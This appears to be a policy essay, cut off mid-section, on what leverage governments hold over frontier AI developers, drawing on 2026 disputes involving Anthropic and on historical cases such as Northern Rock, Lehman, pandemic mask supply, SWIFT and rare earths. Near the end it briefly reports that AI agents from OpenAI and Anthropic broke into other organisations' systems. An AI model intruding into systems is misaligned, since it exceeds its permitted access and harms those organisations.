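# Can regulators find their leverage over AI developers before a crisis?

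## What a leverage point over an AI developer is

A leverage point over an AI developer, or lever for short, is something a government can grant, withhold or impose that would change what the developer does. Export licences, public contracts, fines and building permits for data centres are possible levers. A government looks for one when it needs a company to stop training a model, disclose how the model behaves or take it off the market, and the company has refused. Officials have often learned what they can compel only during a confrontation, an open dispute in which a government tries to make a developer do what it has refused or failed to do. Whether they could learn this earlier depends first on who the developers are and what they cannot do without.

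### The developers and what they need

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are American examples, and DeepSeek is a Chinese one. The group is small because a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten.

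Lawmakers usually define frontier models by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold based on its capabilities, as the think tank Third Way explains. Ball and Ramakrishnan distrust such thresholds. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in a Californian bill of that year. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have the rules cover companies, for example based on annual research spending. Companies are also the natural place to look for leverage, since they sign leases, hire people and answer letters from officials.

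Chips are the most discussed of a developer's needs. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, report that Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines used to make them. The chips sit in data centres that use a lot of power, and most developers use capacity that Amazon, Microsoft or Google operates.

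Anthropic gave an unusually detailed public picture of the other inputs when it filed to sell shares in October 2026. It plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its compute commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) identifies a threat to the company's margins, because those bills are fixed while the customers meant to cover them can leave at any time. Capital looks less pressing for now, since by Mowshowitz's count the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it. Staff are also an input, though perhaps a shrinking one, as Anthropic told investors that its own models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly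 do its research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Legal permission is another leverage point, and it is easy to forget because a company normally has it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard notice that the company may not sell the shares until the registration takes effect. Permission to sell the product matters more. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Washington could stop Anthropic from serving customers linked to China, and how Beijing could respond by limiting access to American models.

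### Who regulates them

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of the rules in force up to June 2026, describes a patchwork instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release. An executive order of June 2026 invites companies to give the government early access, but they can decline. The government can give orders on exports, however, and it gave one that same month.

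California, New York and Illinois have passed binding laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls this the right starting point for a technology that moves so fast. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois requires an outside evaluation, while California only requires developers to disclose whether they had one. According to Brookings, California's law, S.B. 53, favors disclosure over restrictions on what a model may do.

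More pressure may come from Congress and state attorneys general after the November 2026 elections. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026), a law firm's client alert, advises AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. A new statute is less certain. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that it would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. The European Commission and its AI Office apply the EU's AI Act. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but does not license them.

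### Four conditions

Curl and Rozenshtein sort the AI economy into seven groups of actors, from chip makers to end users, and describe each group as a potential leverage point. "Potential" is the right word. For a particular government facing a particular developer, the potential becomes real only when four things are true together:

1. The developer depends on something and cannot soon replace it.
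2. The government has lawful authority over that thing.
3. The government has the staff and the information to act.
4. The government can bear the cost of acting.

Curl and Rozenshtein come close to this when they discuss enforcement, saying that an agency needs statutory authority, technical expertise and a budget. The list should also include the developer's dependence on what the government controls and the harm to the government of using its power, because an enforceable power can still fail to change what the developer does, or hurt the government more than the developer.

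A threat gives a government leverage only if the developer depends on what it would lose. Suppose a government threatens to cancel a $50 million research grant to Anthropic. The government has the authority to cancel the grant, one official could do it in an afternoon, and the treasury would save money. But Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and would barely notice the loss.

A regulator's legal authority can fail even when everything else is in place. Hawaii and California passed laws against deceptive AI-generated media in elections. Federal courts blocked both because, according to Curl and Rozenshtein, the laws were broad enough to chill parody and satire. Those laws regulated content rather than model training, but a developer's lawyers would make a similar argument against an order to change what a model may say.

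Missing information is harder to spot, because nothing visibly goes wrong. A developer might promise a certain safety test in the framework it publishes under California's law, and then skip the test. The state would have a law on its side and a market too large for the developer to abandon, and bringing a case would cost the state little. But it may never learn that it had a case, because officials cannot easily observe whether a company's internal practice matches its public commitments. Curl and Rozenshtein note that enforcement then depends on whistleblowers, audits and investigations, and California made the audit optional.

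Regulators can also be unaware of what a developer depends on. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen ties to suppliers, investors and hosts. Only four appeared by name on both sides. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus does not mention Akamai, so an official who used the prospectus to list suppliers would miss it.

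A government gets little leverage from its bluntest powers when using them would do so much other harm that a developer can wait out the threat. A government with power over the chip trade could in principle cut off chips to every large data centre on its territory. But chips are general-purpose, and Curl and Rozenshtein observe that restricting them constrains medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons work. They add that a country may leave its own chip industry alone for fear of losing ground to rivals.

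How much harm to itself a government will accept to pressure a developer depends on what it is demanding. No government would restrict its own chip supply over a late incident report, but it might to stop a model that was about to cause a disaster. So it makes little sense to say that a government "has leverage over Anthropic" without saying what it wants Anthropic to do.

### Four things that resemble leverage

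Legal authority is what officials most often mistake for leverage. The Securities and Exchange Commission has undisputed authority to delay Anthropic's share sale, but that gives it very little leverage over how Anthropic trains a model. The commission's job is to see that investors get proper disclosure, and Anthropic has enough cash that it could wait out a delay.

Influence, by contrast, means the government gets what it asks for but can't insist on it. The testing agreements with the Commerce Department, as CSIS describes them, are an example. They may produce more useful information than any statute has so far, but they would be least useful in a confrontation, when the company has a reason to stop cooperating. The line between influence and leverage isn't always sharp. WilmerHale warns companies to think carefully before they make voluntary commitments and to check them against what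 they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general, which suggests that a voluntary promise can later acquire legal weight.

A chokepoint is a supplier or network node that many depend on and cannot soon replace. ASML is a chokepoint for nearly every AI developer in the world, but governments differ in their ability to use it. The Netherlands can regulate ASML directly, while most other governments would have to persuade the Dutch to act.

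People also confuse leverage with a technical off-switch, which lets engineers turn a model off but does not give anyone outside the company the power to make them do it. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS finds no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. In June 2026 the federal government had no shutdown law to rely on, but it used an export directive to get two Anthropic models withdrawn from foreign users.

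### Four degrees of discovery

Knowledge of a lever also comes in degrees. A lawyer who has spotted a useful clause in a statute knows something, but much less than an official who has used the clause and seen how the company responded.

| Degree | What has happened | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | Someone has written down that the government could do this | Whether the law allows it in this case |
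| Found lawful | A court, or a legal opinion that the government would defend in court, has concluded that the power reaches the case | Whether officials can carry it out in time |
| Rehearsed | Officials have worked through the steps in an exercise or a trial | How the developer will really respond |
| Used with known effect | A government has pulled the lever, and observers can say what the developer did because of it | Whether it would work again, or on another company |

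The export directive stands near the top of this scale. On 12 June 2026 the government barred people who are not US citizens from Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. By 30 June the Commerce Department had finished a security review and lifted the limits, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. The directive's effect on access is therefore known down to the number of days, but its effect on anything else Anthropic did, such as how it designs its next model, is much less clear.

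A lever does not have to pass through the table's degrees in order. The Department of War used one before any court had ruled on it, when it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it bars the supplier's products from them. In August 2026 a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and called the government's actions retaliatory. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and by late October, Nolan reports, Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The designation counts as used while its lawfulness is still being contested in court, so recording only the highest degree reached would leave out the dispute.

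### Three hard cases

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Suppose thousands of people have downloaded such a model, it turns out to be dangerous, and the government orders its developer to withdraw it. All four conditions may hold, and the developer takes the files down, but the copies keep running on other people's machines. The government still had leverage under the definition, which concerns only what a developer does, but the developer no longer controlled the model. To reach the copies, a government would need leverage over whoever runs them, which means cloud providers, businesses that build on the model and, hardest of all, individual users, whom no agency could monitor one by one. Leverage over the developer of an open-weight model therefore has to work before release.

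An American agency cannot send binding orders to a laboratory in Hangzhou, but it may still have leverage if it has authority over something the laboratory depends on, such as chips. Curl and Rozenshtein consider chip controls most valuable in this situation, where ordinary enforcement is impractical. They also acknowledge that this leverage weakens over time. Controls encourage the target to invest in alternatives, and a shortage of chips may have pushed DeepSeek towards more efficient methods that need fewer of them. American policy has wavered too, with the Trump administration most recently allowing Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China. The European Union faces the same problem of authority with most frontier developers, which are American or Chinese. It makes none of the leading AI chips, so its main leverage is access to its market.

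The last case is a developer that the government itself relies on. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused a term that would have let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Refusing to buy from a company is about the simplest lever a government has, but here agencies had to give up a tool they were using, so the disruption grew with the number of offices that depended on it.

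Anthropic may not have depended much on the federal money, either. Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by Mowshowitz's figures, and in October it was still fighting in court. The company did warn investors that the feud could lead other customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. If the government has leverage, it probably works through these private buyers, who would rather not be caught between a supplier and the Pentagon. A government that cannot easily replace a developer also gives that developer leverage over it.

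## Leverage over firms and states that was found after harm

Long before AI developers existed, governments depended on companies they could not easily replace. They have depended this way on banks, mask makers and foreign refineries, and several times officials worked out what they could do about it only after the damage had begun. In most of these cases, someone in government had foreseen the problem.

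### Northern Rock, 2007

Northern Rock, a bank in Newcastle, was Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender by 2007. It raised more than 70 per cent of its money from other banks and investors rather than from savers. When those lenders cut their lending in August 2007, Northern Rock asked the Bank of England for an emergency loan. After news of the loan broke in mid-September, customers queued outside its branches and withdrew £4.6 billion within days.

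The government lacked resolution authority, the legal power to take over a failing bank and wind it down in an orderly way. British law treated a failed bank like any other failed business. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), ordinary insolvency would have kept depositors from their savings for months, and the Treasury expected it to cost taxpayers between £2 billion and £10 billion. The Treasury also considered closing the bank gradually, but discovered that Northern Rock closed accounts by hand, so repaying everyone would have taken 10 to 12 weeks, with mistakes in about a quarter of cases. Nationalisation needed a new law that nobody had drafted, so the Treasury guaranteed the deposits and hoped to find a buyer.

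Officials had noticed the gap three years earlier. From 2004 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, ran exercises to test their plans for various crises. One of the first dealt with a major institution that had run short of cash. It did not directly test the harder problem of an insolvent firm whose failure threatened the whole system, and the write-up noted that thinking was undeveloped on who would deal with such a firm and how. In 2005 the three bodies concluded that the law effectively let them only bail out such a firm or let it fail, and that this would not be enough in a crisis.

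The audit explains, probably correctly, that nothing followed because the economy was doing well and the Treasury gave priority to other crisis planning. The exercises had also covered a cyber attack and a flu pandemic, and the Treasury's financial stability team consisted of one senior civil servant and 16 officials. After two more exercises, in December 2006 and March 2007, the three bodies decided that Britain needed a special insolvency procedure for banks. In May 2007 they agreed to write a consultation document, which the Treasury meant to finish by the autumn, but the run came before it was finished.

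In the UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), Edward Leigh, who chaired the House of Commons committee that examines public spending, complained that "nothing much was done" about a weakness evident since 2004. That is a little harsh on the officials who had taken the work up again by early 2007, though their work had produced only a consultation document and no new powers.

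The delay was expensive. The Treasury's guarantees covered up to £51 billion of the bank's liabilities during the five-month search for a private buyer. The authorities spent nearly £27 million on professional advice, and the bank spent another £52 million on its own advisers and on bidders' costs. When the Treasury chose nationalisation in February 2008, it expected a net subsidy of £1.3 billion, but that figure depended on a guess about the bank's eventual sale price. *Treasury too slow to buy up Northern Rock, says PAC* (Johnstone, 2012) reports that Leigh's committee returned to the subject in 2012 and concluded that the slowness had made a loss to taxpayers almost inevitable.

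The Treasury also made little use of a lever it already had. From September 2007, Northern Rock could not have survived without public support. The Bank of England attached conditions to its loan, including a veto over dividends and restructuring. Yet Northern Rock continued to lend people up to 125 per cent of the value of their homes. It made over £1.8 billion of these loans between September 2007 and February 2008, about £1 billion of which honoured earlier promises. The National Audit Office thought the Treasury could have asked for tighter limits. The Treasury believed the bank had to keep lending to remain an attractive business, and its lawyers had advised it to leave such decisions to the directors.

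Parliament passed an emergency law in February 2008, and the Treasury used it to take over Northern Rock that month. Seven months later another mortgage lender, Bradford & Bingley, got into trouble. The regulator declared it in default on a Saturday. By Monday the Treasury had nationalised it and sold its deposits and branches to Abbey National. Auditors considered it crucial to that speed that the power was already in law, though it also helped that officials had been watching the bank and had been through the process once before.

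The Banking Act 2009 made the arrangements permanent. It lets the authorities sell a failing bank, move its business into a temporary "bridge bank" or nationalise it. The Bank of England used these powers on the Dunfermline Building Society the month after the Act became law.

### Lehman Brothers and AIG, 2008

In 2008, American regulators could take over a failing ordinary bank, but not Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with about $600 billion of assets. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act did let the Federal Reserve (the Fed) lend to firms other than ordinary banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances", provided the loan was secured to the satisfaction of the regional Reserve Bank that made it. Congress wrote the clause in the 1930s, and the Fed seldom used it before 2008, according to *The Legal Criteria for Fed Assistance* (Ball, 2018). That year the Fed used it to rescue Bear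 Stearns in March, allowed Lehman to go bankrupt on 15 September, and agreed to lend the insurer AIG $85 billion the next day.

The Fed's chairman told Congress that the difference was a legal one. Lehman needed capital and an open-ended guarantee to open for business that Monday, and no agency had the authority to provide either (Bernanke 2010, *Lessons from the failure of Lehman Brothers*). Baxter (2010), the New York Fed's chief lawyer, gave a fuller account in *Too Big to Fail*. Barclays had been ready to buy Lehman, but it could not guarantee Lehman's trades without a vote of its own shareholders, and the British authorities would not waive the vote. Someone else would have had to back Lehman for weeks with what Baxter calls a "naked" guarantee, unsecured and unlimited, which the New York Fed had no power to give. Baxter also thought a loan to Lehman's parent company would have failed,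 because creditors would have kept pulling their money out.

Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, reviewed the documents gathered by two official investigations and came to the opposite conclusion. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, Ball (2016) argues that the Fed had the authority to lend to Lehman against collateral and that such a loan would have kept the firm open.

The simplest version of the argument is arithmetic. At realistic prices, Lehman's assets and its liabilities each came to about $570 billion. But $115 billion of the liabilities was unsecured debt that would not fall due for at least a year. Suppose every other creditor demanded payment at once and Lehman could sell nothing. It would have had to borrow

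$570 billion − $115 billion = $455 billion,

and could have offered $570 billion of assets as security. The Fed could have marked those assets down by a fifth and still covered the loan. Ball thinks the actual need was much smaller, about $88 billion, against at least $131 billion of assets of a kind the Fed was already accepting from investment banks. In a later book the figures are $84 billion and $114 billion (Ball (2018), in *Lehman's Collateral and the Feasibility of Liquidity Support*).

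Lehman had overvalued its property investments, by $15 billion to $30 billion according to other banks, and Ball's $570 billion figure already allows for this. *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a sceptical reply published by Money and Banking and written by friends of Ball's, questions whether Lehman was solvent, whether the Fed had authority to lend to an insolvent firm, and whether lending would have limited the crisis. Ball seems to have the better case on authority, since section 13(3) did not then require a borrower to be solvent. The doubt about the wider crisis is harder to answer, because a loan would have given Lehman time, but nobody knows how Lehman would have used it.

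Ball's account of what officials said at the time is stronger evidence than any estimate of what might have happened. From the spring until the last weekend before the bankruptcy, Fed staff discussed ways to support Lehman. In the surviving record, Ball found little discussion of Lehman's collateral and no discussion of whether section 13(3) allowed a loan. Eight days after the bankruptcy, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because investors had had time to prepare. The explanation that Lehman's collateral was inadequate first came on 7 October. Bernanke later said his earlier testimony had given a mistaken impression. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission asked for the size of the collateral shortfall in dollars but did not get a figure.

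The Fed also made bankruptcy harder to avoid. It let Lehman's New York trading arm borrow only against assets that had been on its own books that Friday, and it refused to lend to the London arm. A week later it was lending to the London arms of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. Ball thinks Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, really made the decision. Paulson had no legal authority over Fed loans and did not want to become "Mr. Bailout". On this reading, politics stopped the Fed from using leverage it already had.

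Lawyers often give advice by phone in a crisis, so a missing memo doesn't prove that nobody took legal advice. Still, the Fed had been testing Lehman's cash position since the spring, and it could have settled the legal question in writing well before September.

The AIG loan makes the Fed's explanation harder to accept. Much of the security consisted of shares in AIG's insurance subsidiaries, which were private and had no market price. Baxter testified that these shares "fully secured every penny". But two days before the loan, a New York Fed memo had cautioned that the insurers' assets might not cover AIG's needs, and on the morning of the loan a group of banks had backed out of lending $75 billion on similar terms. Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed in 2008, later testified that there was a substantial risk of losing billions, perhaps tens of billions. (As Ball points out, Geithner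 was then defending the harshness of the terms, so he had a reason to stress the risk.) Ball asked the Fed for its valuation of the collateral, sued to get it, and lost. The law had not changed between Monday and Tuesday, and on the public evidence the AIG loan may well have been the riskier of the two.

The government took 79.9 per cent of AIG in return. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued. According to Justia's summary of *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017), the trial court held that taking the shares violated the Federal Reserve Act but awarded no compensation. In 2017, almost nine years after the government took the stake, the appeals court set that finding aside because the claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. It did not rule on whether the taking was lawful. The Federal Reserve (2015) has always maintained that it was.

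Many economists believe that Lehman's collapse greatly worsened the crisis and the recession that followed. Within weeks Congress gave the Treasury power to issue guarantees, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act created a resolution procedure for large financial firms outside ordinary banking, along with plans and stress tests to prepare for it. The Fed's rescue of AIG had shown how much section 13(3) allowed, so the same Act limited its use to providing liquidity to the financial system and barred the Fed from using it to rescue a single firm. Some members of Congress thought this still left the Fed too much discretion (Congressional Research Service, 2015).

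### Masks and ventilators, 2020

The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 US law, lets the president direct private production for national defence. It grew out of the emergency powers of the Second World War, and Congress has renewed it more than 50 times, according to the White House (2020). Title I lets the government require manufacturers to fill its orders first and control how scarce goods are distributed. Title III lets it pay for new factories and equipment.

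In August 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a four-day pandemic exercise involving 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. Participants responded to a fictional strain of bird flu that spread between people across the country. The *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (HHS, 2020) describes what they learned.

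They found that the United States could not make enough of almost anything it would need, including vaccines, needles, syringes and N95 masks. Imports would not make up the shortage, because world output would also fall short and other countries would keep supplies for their own people. HHS would need more than $10 billion as soon as a new strain appeared.

After four days, the participants had also not determined "how, or if" the DPA could get companies to make medical supplies. The Act's definition of national defence does not explicitly include health care, and some participants were unsure whether HHS could issue priority orders in an emergency that fell outside the Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster relief. They did not discuss Title III, which deals with the shortage of factories that worried them. HHS recommended clarifying how the DPA could be used, if at all, and explaining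 the Act to the other agencies.

During the H1N1 flu pandemic in 2009, a junior analyst at the Department of Transportation had already worked with colleagues in other agencies on how the Act could be used in such an emergency, as the analyst later recalled in War on the Rocks. The people in the 2019 exercise seem to have started over without using whatever that group concluded.

HHS dated its report January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19. Nobody could have built a mask industry in the time left, but it was much easier to settle whether the Act applied to masks and ventilators. President Trump did that on 18 March by signing an executive order finding that they met the Act's criteria, which the government could have done at any point in the previous decade.

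On 27 March Trump ordered HHS to use the Act to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators. The company was already preparing to build them with a smaller manufacturer, so it is hard to say how much the order changed.

In its dispute with 3M, the administration wanted the company to bring in masks from its foreign factories and stop sending American-made ones to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected that stopping these exports would endanger health workers there and lead other countries to retaliate, leaving the United States with fewer masks. The two sides settled within days. 3M agreed to import 166.5 million masks over three months, mostly from China, and kept its right to export. The president had authority that 3M could hardly ignore, but the government could not accept the consequences of enforcing its demand in full.

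By September 2021, agencies had used the DPA and similar measures more than 100 times for medical supplies, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. They issued 73 priority contracts and orders and backed 60 projects, mostly to expand domestic production. GAO also found that nobody kept a central account of these uses and that agencies had not identified how they would use the powers next, and the lessons of 2009 may have been lost in much the same way.

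A misunderstood statute did not cause the shortages of spring 2020, when nurses wore the same mask for days. A priority order decides who gets the next mask off the line, but it does not produce more masks, at least not soon. The exercise's finding about production was more serious, and acting on it would have taken years and billions of dollars. The legal doubt mattered less, but removing it would have cost almost nothing.

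### The SWIFT network, 2001 and 2012

SWIFT is a bank-owned cooperative in Belgium that carries payment instructions between banks. It holds no money, but most international transfers depend on it, which makes it a chokepoint. The United States and its allies have used it both to monitor payments and to cut banks off.

Officials trying to stop money laundering approached SWIFT in the early 1990s, but SWIFT refused them access to its data. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury tried again with subpoenas, which it had the authority to issue because SWIFT stored a copy of its messages at a data centre in Virginia.

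The Treasury does not seem to have known how much data it could get until SWIFT responded to its requests. Those requests were narrow at first and tied to terrorism, according to Privacy International's *Pulling a Swift one*. SWIFT replied that it could not search its records for individual people. According to John Snow, a later Treasury secretary, it offered access to all its records instead. SWIFT, however, describes compulsory subpoenas for "limited sets of data" (Swift (2007)). The two accounts may be compatible, if the limits concerned dates or countries rather than names.

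The arrangement stayed secret for almost five years. At first it relied on little more than trust, but after about two years SWIFT's executives grew unhappy with spoken assurances, and the two sides agreed on stronger safeguards. American newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. Some officials worried that an urgent, temporary measure had become permanent without specific approval from Congress, according to Finextra's *US government taps Swift data*. Stuart Levey of the Treasury called the programme legal and proper, and defended it at a House hearing the following month (U.S. House of Representatives, *The Terror Finance Tracking Program*, 2006).

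This leverage weakened once it became public. European governments and privacy regulators objected, and SWIFT opened a centre in Switzerland so that messages within Europe no longer had to pass through Virginia, which put them beyond the reach of an American subpoena. The United States had to negotiate an agreement with the European Union to see them again. The agreement took effect in August 2010 and included European conditions.

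Using SWIFT to exclude a country took longer. By 2012 Washington had spent years persuading banks one at a time to stop dealing with Iran. Removing Iranian banks from the network was technically simple and would achieve much of the same result at once. But SWIFT was a Belgian company and regarded itself as neutral. The United States' power to subpoena records from a data centre in Virginia did not entitle it to choose SWIFT's members.

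The United States could not directly prohibit SWIFT from serving Iranian banks, so in February 2012 a Senate committee approved a bill that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT and its directors. The European Union then prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on the EU sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them on 17 March. SWIFT's chief executive called the step extraordinary and unprecedented.

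Iran's oil exports roughly halved over the next year or so. It is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to losing access to SWIFT, because a European oil embargo and new American sanctions on Iran's central bank took effect in the same period. Most of the banks regained access in 2016, after Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Other governments had noticed the exclusion. Russia began building its own messaging system in 2014, when Western politicians talked of cutting it off over Crimea, and China launched a system for cross-border payments in 2015. By the time the European Union excluded several large Russian banks in 2022, Russia had had eight years to prepare.

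### Rare earths, 2010 and 2025

Rare earths are 17 metals with many uses, most importantly in the powerful magnets inside electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. In 2010 China produced more than 95 per cent of the world's supply, which gave it leverage over the countries that imported them. This case concerns how those countries responded after they felt the effects of that leverage.

In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. About two weeks later Japanese importers reported that shipments of rare earths from China had stopped. Beijing denied ordering an embargo, and whether it did is still disputed, partly because China had already cut its export quotas for every country that summer. Prices rose several times over before peaking in 2011.

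The dependence was already known. In April 2010, auditors had told the US Congress that rebuilding an American supply chain for rare earths might take up to 15 years.

Japan took the shock most seriously. Its government set aside about 100 billion yen for substitutes, recycling and new sources, and in 2011 a state agency and a trading house put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company. Japan's reliance on China fell from roughly 90 per cent to about 60 per cent over the following decade. The United States relied more on trade law and the market. The United States, Japan and the European Union challenged China's quotas at the World Trade Organization and won in 2014, and China then dropped them.

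The market did less well. High prices had revived the only large American mine, at Mountain Pass in California, but prices then collapsed and its owner, Molycorp, went bankrupt in 2015. For years, the next owner sent most of the ore it mined to China for processing.

In April 2025 China answered new American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven of the heavier rare earths, and magnets containing them, to any country. China had competitors in mining by then, but it still did about 90 per cent of the world's refining and made a similar share of the magnets. Ford stopped a Chicago plant for a week in May, and carmakers in Europe and Japan also lost production. Even Japan had secured mainly the lighter elements. Lynas produced its first dysprosium, one of the heavier ones, in May.

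The 2014 victory was of little use because it concerned quotas. China was now using licences and citing national security, so challenging it would have required a new case and more years of waiting.

The United States looked for its own leverage in the middle of the dispute. It restricted exports of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane to China, and relaxed the restrictions that summer when China agreed to resume licensing. In October China announced much wider controls, but suspended them for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of the month.

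The Pentagon did not address the economics that had made Molycorp fail until July 2025. It then agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for its main product for ten years, so that the mine could survive a period of cheap Chinese supply. Members of Congress had been proposing government support for the industry since before the first crisis. By 2025, the 15 years that the auditors had allowed for rebuilding the industry had passed, and the United States was still in the early stages.

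### Unknown, unlawful or unused

A government can lack leverage because it does not know a lever exists, because the law forbids a known lever or nobody has tested it, or because it does not use a lawful lever it knows about. The five cases contain at least seven levers, spread unevenly across these three categories.

| Lever | When someone noticed | When a government created or used it | Group |
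|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a failing British bank | 2004 | 2008 | Known but unlawful |
| Secured Fed loan to Lehman's parent company | Spring 2008 | Never | Disputed |
| Fed loan to AIG for a majority stake | September 2008 | September 2008 | Known but untested |
| DPA orders for pandemic supplies | 2009 | 2020 | Known but untested |
| SWIFT's full message records | 2001, on asking | 2001 | Unknown |
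| Cutting Iranian banks off from SWIFT | Before 2012 | 2012 | Known but unused |
| Large-scale US support for rare-earth production | 2010 | 2025 | Known but unused |

Only the SWIFT records come close to being unknown. Officials knew the records existed, but not how much SWIFT would hand over.

Which group Lehman belongs in depends on whether the Fed could lawfully have rescued it, as Ball argues, or could not, as Bernanke maintained. A new statute could have supplied missing authority, but it would not have helped if the Fed already had that authority and didn't use it. Congress mostly legislated as though Bernanke was right. The grouping of Iran's exclusion from SWIFT also depends on which government is considered, because the European Union had authority over SWIFT, while the United States had to use threats and diplomacy to get its way.

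The remedies differ too. Someone has to search for an unknown lever. An unlawful one needs legislation, which is easiest to write in quiet times, though the Treasury discovered that this is also when it is hardest to find time for it. An untested lever may need only a legal opinion or a small trial. If a lever is unused, the government has to decide how much harm it will accept, which research can't settle. An official who wants to know whether the state could make an AI developer withdraw a model would do well to ask which of these problems the state has, because a new law won't help if the government is afraid to use the powers it already has.

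### What failures cannot show

People study Northern Rock and Lehman because they went wrong, and a gap that officials noticed and quietly closed rarely gets an official inquiry. These cases therefore can't show that governments usually see trouble coming and then do nothing.

Suppose that exercises expose 100 weaknesses, officials repair 90 of them, and five of the remaining ten lead to crises. A historian who looks only at crises will find an ignored warning in the files each time and may well conclude that exercises are useless, even though officials acted on nine warnings out of ten. These numbers are invented, but the five cases are consistent with them and with much worse ones.

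The cases may also make advance notice look more common than it is. After a disaster, investigators with legal powers read everything, and in a large bureaucracy somebody has usually written a memo warning about almost any problem. Nobody counts the memos about problems that never happened. Unknown levers, on the other hand, tend to be undercounted, because if a government never discovers that it could have done something, no inquiry will record the failure. Finding one unknown lever out of seven is therefore weak evidence of how common they are.

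British officials had foreseen, in writing, the need for a power over banks that they still lacked in 2007. The cases can therefore rule out one simple explanation for the lack, that nobody could have foreseen the need. This holds however many other gaps the officials closed.

To find out how often foresight works, someone would have to start from the warnings and follow each one forward. The British exercises would be a good place to begin, since they covered cyber attacks and pandemics as well as failing banks, and a researcher could check what became of each weakness they exposed. In 2009 the National Audit Office recommended that after every exercise the authorities agree a plan with target dates and review their progress at intervals. It wanted the gaps closed, but following its advice would also produce a list of the warnings officials had acted on.

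## Disputes that showed which levers governments hold over AI developers

Governments openly confronted AI developers at least three times in 2026. The Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two restrictions on its models. The US Commerce Department limited who could use two new Anthropic models. The European Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In all three cases, governments acted before any disaster on the scale of a bank collapse, which makes these cases a slightly fairer sample than a list of failed banks. But the sample includes only public disputes, so it would miss any case in which a developer gave in quietly.

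### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms always ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon accepted this for a long time. It granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed account of what went wrong. The court ruled for Anthropic, but its account rests mostly on facts that the government did not dispute.

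In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to lift every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put such a clause in all its AI contracts, so an exception for Anthropic would have gone against his own policy.

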